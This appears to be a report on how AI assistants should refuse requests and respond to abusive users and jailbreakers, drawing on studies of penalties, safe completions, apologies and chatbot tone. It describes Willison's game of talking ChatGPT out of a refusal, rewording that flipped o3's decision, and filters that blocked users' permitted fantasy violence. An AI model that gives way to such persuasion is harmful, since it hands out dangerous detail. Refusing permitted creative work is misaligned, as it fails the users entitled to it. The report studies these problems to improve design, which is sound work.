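| One automated flag | No penalty; a second check in context | Software |
| A confirmed breach | An immediate notice that quotes the message and names the rule | Software |
| Another breach after the notice | The assistant ends the conversation | Software |
| Repeated breaches that put people at risk | Suspension for a few days, with the evidence and a way to appeal | A trained reviewer |
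| More such breaches after a suspension | Closure of the account | A second reviewer |
| A credible threat to a real person, or a serious attempt to get help with a weapon | Immediate suspension, with review within a day | Software first, then a reviewer |

Under this scheme, somebody who only insults the assistant can lose conversations but not their account. This is more lenient than a general ban on abuse, because it is uncertain whether the insults harm anyone and software often mistakes fiction for abuse. A provider that thinks its models may well be able to suffer has a reason to be stricter, but it would still need a person to read the chats before closing an account.

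### The case against it

A ladder of penalties lets everyone break the rules a few times before facing a serious penalty. Riot has become stricter with the worst offenders. It announced in a League of Legends */dev* post about a 2026 update that hate speech, threats and severe aggression in chat would now lead to bans from the game, instead of only a loss of chat. Players had complained that people who said awful things could start another match immediately. Riot said it was making the change now because it was confident in its detection models. The last row of the table takes the same approach, but a provider with weaker detection would wrongly suspend more people.

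Organised groups can exploit unpunished attempts more easily than individuals can. If 900 people join an attack, they have 900 first warnings to use up before anyone faces a suspension. The scheme needs a separate defence against campaigns, such as the monitoring that revealed the attack on Zo. This defence has to block the method of attack without waiting to punish each person.

Explanations can also help attackers. Telling a jailbreaker exactly which phrase set off a filter shows him what to change, although telling a player that he used a slur reveals nothing secret. A provider can reduce this risk by naming the rule and quoting the whole message without saying how the software detected it. It can't do much to stop users who want attention from posting the official warning.

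Others doubt that punishment reforms people. *Community Begins Where Moderation Ends* cites decades of research on crime as evidence that punishment alone does not work, and recommends rehabilitation with help from the community. *Punishment and Its Discontents* argues that permanent bans in *League of Legends* mostly create a stereotype of "the most toxic player" instead of making anyone behave better. Both papers are about a game whose players meet each other. A person who insults an assistant in private has no community of users to return to, so the provider has fewer alternatives to punishment.

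Results from games also may not carry over to assistants. A player who loses an account may lose purchases and years of progress, but someone using a free chatbot may only need another email address. Dmitri Williams, a social scientist quoted by Scientific American, warned that games have very specific incentives and that what curbs bad behaviour in *League of Legends* might not work elsewhere. Graduated penalties should work best on paying subscribers and people who keep their projects in one account. Providers dealing with a troll who opens a new free account every day will have to depend on limits that apply from the first message, such as withholding riskier features from new accounts.

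## Designing refusals for users who treat them as a challenge

In *A new AI game*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described a game he played with ChatGPT in the week of its release. The player opens a new chat and types "Give me ideas for crimes to do". ChatGPT refuses, and the player then has to talk it into providing a detailed list. The blunt opening request makes this much harder because ChatGPT takes earlier messages into account. Willison howled with laughter while playing and eventually got it to suggest cannibalism. He thought OpenAI must have worked hard on its safeguards, because otherwise the game would not have worked.

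### Obstacle, feedback and score

The refusal gave Willison an obstacle. If ChatGPT had answered at once, he would have had a list of crimes and nothing to do.

The refusal also gave the user feedback. ChatGPT replied that crime is against the law and suggested that he talk to a friend or a professional if he felt upset. A player can tell from this reply that ChatGPT thought he was really planning a crime, and that a different approach might work better. If a later reply includes part of the answer, the player knows he is getting closer.

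Players of this game measure success by how outrageous ChatGPT's list of evil ideas is. Willison kept asking for more after ChatGPT had given in, so the game had no obvious end.

An operator has to refuse if the answer would be dangerous, but it can choose how much feedback and reward the refusal provides. This choice matters most for users who enjoy the challenge itself. Grosse and Ebert's survey showed that many others just want an answer, and a good refusal should direct them to whatever help is allowed.

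### Firm or partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. One request was for classic jokes, which participants imagined wanting either for a light-hearted book they were compiling or to offend people.

Participants rated flat refusals worst. Partial answers, which gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on, lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals that gave an explanation or suggested a safer topic came in between. Participants liked full answers best even when they were imagining a malicious motive, so their ratings aren't enough to decide what an assistant should do.

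The ratings also don't capture a flaw in the partial answers, which looked cooperative but didn't indicate that anything was missing. This might spoil the game for a jailbreaker, who would see no refusal to overcome, but an honest user could mistake a vague answer for the best the assistant can do. Each participant judged single, prewritten replies, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have tried again.

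OpenAI has developed a more open kind of partial answer, which it calls a safe completion. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that older training taught models to answer or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. They show the weakness of this with two versions of a question that asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full but gave the more suspicious one a one-line refusal. Users who like puzzles can treat a refusal from such a model as a puzzle to solve by finding the right wording.

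Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. Training scores each reply by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a flat refusal is perfectly safe but scores only 0.2 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.2. An equally safe general answer with a helpfulness of 0.7 gets 0.7, while a complete but dangerous answer gets nothing. The model therefore learns to give whatever help it safely can. However, the formula can also reward slightly unsafe answers. One with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.5 would get 0.5 and beat the flat refusal, so the result depends heavily on how strictly the grader marks borderline answers.

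OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. It compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its safe answers were more helpful. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measured the quality of replies, not whether users give up. The company also used the method in GPT-5.

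Safe completions would change Willison's game. OpenAI's revised policy allows a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, for example, so a player who asked for crime ideas might get a bland list straight away and find the win disappointing. But the player could then start a new game in which each extra detail counts as progress. A flat refusal reveals less about how close the player is. Partial answers therefore suit subjects where a little more detail does no harm, while a fixed refusal is safer for weapons. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should also refuse to give users who state a clear intent to cause harm even general information it would give others.

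A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal but steers the model toward adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. This seems a good compromise for subjects that need a clear limit, since the user can see the limit and still gets something useful.

### Reasons and moral judgements

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies. About 70 percent of the refusals gave an ethical or legal reason, 23 percent gave none, 6 percent cited the model's rules, and 1 percent claimed the model was unable to help. Many refusals also included help, and in 39 percent the model supplied a safer alternative in the same reply.

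Li, Wang and colleagues worry that refusals that give moral reasons blame users and may leave them feeling ashamed or provoked. Even in refusals about suicide and self-harm, models criticised the request around 40 percent of the time. Some replies to violent requests expressed concern in a way that implied the user was mentally ill. ChatGPT did something similar but milder when it suggested that a man who was howling with laughter seek professional help.

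The study examined only model responses, so it can't show how users would have reacted. But participants in Zheng, Hu and colleagues' study preferred an explanation to a flat refusal, particularly for its transparency. It is probably best to give a reason that concerns the answer rather than the user's character. "Exact instructions could help someone break into a house" explains the limit to a curious user without accusing them of planning a burglary.

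A refusal, like a penalty notice, should not name the phrase that triggered the filter. Citing company rules as the reason has a different drawback. Users who play against the design need a designer to defy, and telling them "my guidelines don't allow this" reminds them that there is one.

### Apologies and the hostility that follows

Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4 percent. Li, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the companies intended the drop or it was a side effect of other training.

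The audit by Zeng and colleagues might seem to support the change. They examined 721,020 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. By their word list, users were hostile after 3.16 percent of replies with an apology and 1.66 percent of those without one. That is about 15 more hostile messages per 1,000 replies with an apology.

They also calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds of hostility after an apology with the odds after other replies. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. After adjusting for refusals, reply length and the reply's place in the conversation, they got a ratio of 1.56 with the word list and 2.19 with OpenAI's harassment labels. The ratio was above 1 for 20 of the 23 models they analysed separately.

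Comparisons between models show the opposite relationship. Models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. The margin of error is wide, from −0.74 to −0.08, because there are only 24 models.

Both findings can be true. Shop staff mostly apologise when something has gone wrong, so an angry remark often follows an apology. But a shop with polite staff may have fewer arguments than one with rude staff, perhaps because it is better run or attracts calmer customers. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues think that frequent apologies are a sign of a better-trained model, and that better-trained models attract calmer users and frustrate them less.

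Neither finding shows that apologies cause abuse. A wrong answer can lead to both an apology from the assistant and an insult from the user. Angry users also tend to stay angry, and when Zeng and colleagues controlled for earlier hostility, the ratios fell to 1.25 and 1.64. The pattern held when they excluded refusals, and again when they excluded conversations with jailbreak attempts, so jailbreakers don't fully explain it. Poor answers could, since more than half of the genuine apologies the researchers checked only deflected the request, and users may have been reacting to the missing answer. The harassment labels are also a problem, because most of the text they flag isn't aimed at the assistant.

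To find out whether apologies provoke users, a provider would have to add them at random to otherwise identical replies. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports the closest experiment, in which a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa gave abusive users one of several types of scripted reply. Two of these types changed the subject. After the sympathetic one, which included "Sorry to disappoint", 43 percent of users offended again, compared with 47 percent after the plainer one. The difference is small and may be due to the sympathy rather than the apology, but it gives no reason to think that apologies provoke people.

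Zeng and colleagues recommend that after a deflecting apology, an assistant should improve its answer instead of apologising again. This is sensible whatever the cause of the hostility, because another apology does little for a user whose code still doesn't run.

### Humour

For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) collected 2,441 replies that assistants and chatbots gave to sexual remarks and insults. They asked 472 crowd workers how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. Polite refusals scored best, while flirting and insulting the user back scored worst.

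Raters aged 25 to 34 ranked jokes second out of twelve kinds of reply, but those aged 45 and over ranked them last. Raters also found jokes more acceptable after a question about the assistant's gender than after a sexual comment. They were all judging somebody else's conversation, so their answers show which replies onlookers find appropriate but not whether those replies make an abuser stop.

A funny refusal can be a reward for a player. One of the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed enjoyed the model's refusal to write a fight scene more than he would have enjoyed the scene itself. A witty line also makes a good screenshot. Jokes that present the refusal as a victory over the user, such as Zo's "im better than u bye", seem especially likely to make the user try again. A joke is less risky when the conversation is already playful and the answer couldn't hurt anyone.

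### Consistency across attempts

A user who gets a different decision each time has a reason to keep trying. The o3 example shows that a change of tone can change the decision about the same information. One advantage of safe completions is that they judge the answer by what it would let someone do, so the wording of the request should matter less.

Refusals are unlikely to be perfectly consistent, and rare successes may be enough to keep people playing. Players in Dziemian and colleagues' contest kept going although nearly all their attempts failed. This suggests that a low success rate alone won't make people stop, but the contest offered prize money, so it doesn't show how many would persist for fun.

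Consistency can also be unfair. In Willison's game, ChatGPT became more guarded after the opening request, which hinders jailbreakers but also honest people who phrased their first message badly. An assistant should be willing to reconsider when a user provides new information. For instance, if a user who asked about drug doses explains that she is writing a leaflet on overdoses, the assistant may be able to safely tell her more. It should keep the same limit on dangerous detail, because anyone can claim to be writing a leaflet.

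### Silence or a change of subject

Cercas Curry and Rieser's raters ranked not answering second, just below a polite refusal. Silence helps because it gives a player almost no feedback. But Zo's raging users kept cursing when it stopped replying, and an honest user may think the service is broken.

Li, Soylu and Manning provide better evidence because their users were real and had chosen to be offensive. Over three months in 2020, their Alexa chatbot had 13,276 conversations that included offensive remarks. The table shows how many users were offensive again after each kind of reply.

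| Reply | Offended again |
|---|---|
| A polite refusal to discuss the subject | 92% |
| The same refusal and a question on a new subject | 47% |
| The same refusal, the user's name and a new question | 41% |
| A comment that the remark was inappropriate and a new question | 47% |
| Sympathy, an apology and a new question | 43% |
| "Why did you say that?" | 95% |

The new question, such as who the user's favourite musician was, made by far the biggest difference. After a bare refusal, the user can do little except repeat the remark or leave, and a question gives them something else to do. Part of the effect may be almost automatic, since somebody who has just been asked about music will probably answer. But users who stopped offending after a refusal and a new question went on talking for more than 13 turns on average, so the change was not just momentary. Asking why had the opposite effect,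 perhaps because it invited users to repeat themselves.

Li, Soylu and Manning warn that ignoring sexual remarks to a female voice could reinforce gender stereotypes. Their results suggest that designers could easily address this by having the chatbot call the remark inappropriate before changing the subject. Users offended again about as often when it did this as when it did not.

A question about music won't distract someone who is determined to get a forbidden answer, so these percentages probably don't apply to jailbreaking. The underlying idea, that a refusal should leave the user with something better to do than try again, may still be useful.

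Current models respond very differently when a user becomes abusive. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 48 scripted conversations each, in which a user asked for harmless help and became more insulting over five messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro's last reply ended the exchange for good in 24 of its conversations, often with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and GPT-5.6 Sol's did so in 15.

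Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 never ended the exchange this way. Both always said that help was still available, but Opus 4.8 did some of the work in only 8 of its last replies and Fable 5 in only 7. GPT-5.5 carried on working in 38 of its last replies and Grok 4.5 in 44.

The scripts continued whatever the model did, so the study can't show which reply would have calmed a real user. If a user is angry because the code is broken, continuing to work on it will probably help more than offering to help later. A user trying to provoke a reaction may count the model's withdrawal as a win. For a harmless task, a brief comment on the insults followed by more work seems a good first response, but a provider concerned about its models' welfare has a reason to let them leave the conversation sooner.

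### Tone in the Reddit trial

*Taming Toxic Talk* offers some evidence that a calm assistant can make provocation boring. In its trial, some Reddit users cursed at the chatbots or tried to jailbreak them. The chatbots never responded with anger or frustration, and many of these users gave up.

The researchers redesigned the chatbots partway through the study because participants found them condescending. The original chatbots asked people why they had written a comment that moderators had removed. The new ones were more casual and asked about online behaviour in general. After the redesign, the share of conversations with hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent, and the share in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12 to 34 percent.

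But the researchers also changed the invitation, and acceptance fell from about 20 percent to 9 percent. Suppose 1,000 people receive each invitation. About 198 accept the original, and 12 percent of them, or 24 people, are reflective. About 92 accept the new one. If 24 of them are also reflective, the share rises to 26 percent even if the chatbot is no better. This example ignores the control groups, but it shows how much of the change could come from who agreed to talk. The angriest people may also have turned down the vaguer invitation, which would reduce hostility.

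To test whether the conversations changed people, the researchers randomly assigned some of those who had agreed to take part in each wave to a control group that didn't talk to a chatbot. Over the following month, the people who had talked to one were not measurably less toxic than the control group. A better tone may improve the conversation, but operators shouldn't expect it to make users less toxic afterwards.

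### Villains who turn polite

Making refusals less rewarding for jailbreakers can make an assistant worse for other users. The young Character.AI users whom Blake and colleagues studied complained that villains refused to murder anyone and that filters interrupted stories in which a dragon attacked a village or one character punched another. These scenes would be unremarkable in the games and cartoons the users liked. One user only wanted "to be able to describe scars and wounds".

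The same users also complained that the platform allowed too much. Some characters made unwanted romantic advances, even when the user was playing a child or the character's sibling. One user suggested that characters ask for consent before starting a romance. The platform was blocking some of the fantasy violence that users had chosen while allowing sexual behaviour they hadn't chosen. Making it stricter overall would have fixed the unwanted advances but not the blocked violence.

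Role-play is difficult for any system that judges intent from the user's words. OpenAI's policy gives "I want to blow up this building" as an example of clear intent to cause harm, but a player may type that sentence because it is what a villain would say. It is usually safer to limit the detail in such a scene and leave the villain's personality alone. The villain can threaten the city and build the bomb in a story that contains no working instructions. If the assistant must refuse something, it can step out of character for a sentence and then return to the story.

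Leaving working bomb instructions out of a story does little harm to honest writers, since few novels need them. Extreme gore is harder to handle, particularly on a platform with teenage users, because the operator may want to limit the description itself. Letting adults choose how graphic a story can be would satisfy more people than one filter for everyone.

### One refusal in three versions

An operator can compare refusals by considering what the user is likely to do after each one. These are three possible replies to Willison's request for crime ideas.

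| Reply | A player's likely next move | A crime writer's likely next move |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Send the same request in other words | Guess what was wrong, or leave |
| "Nice try! You'll have to be sneakier than that." | Try something sneakier | Explain that it wasn't a trick |
| "I won't help plan a real crime, but I can help with a story. A con artist could sell the same boat to three buyers. Who is your main character?" | Invent a character, or ask for details of the con | Carry on with the story |

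The flat refusal gives the user an obstacle and almost no feedback, so it is the dullest of the three for a player but also no help to the writer. The joke is friendlier, but it practically gives the player the rules for the next round.

The story offer gives the writer what they need and the player an easy, rather unimpressive win. Its weakness is that the player learns fiction is acceptable and may use a story to ask for real instructions. The assistant therefore needs to limit detail inside the story too. If the player asks how to forge the boat's papers, it can say it will leave the method vague, then continue with the buyers' first meeting. The flat refusal with a short reason would be better for a request about explosives, where a small detail might matter.

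An operator could test these guesses by giving each user one of the three replies at random. It should count how many users eventually obtain something they shouldn't have and how many with harmless requests give up. The number of further attempts alone would be misleading, because the story offer includes a question and should get more replies than a flat refusal. Many of those replies may just be about the con artist.
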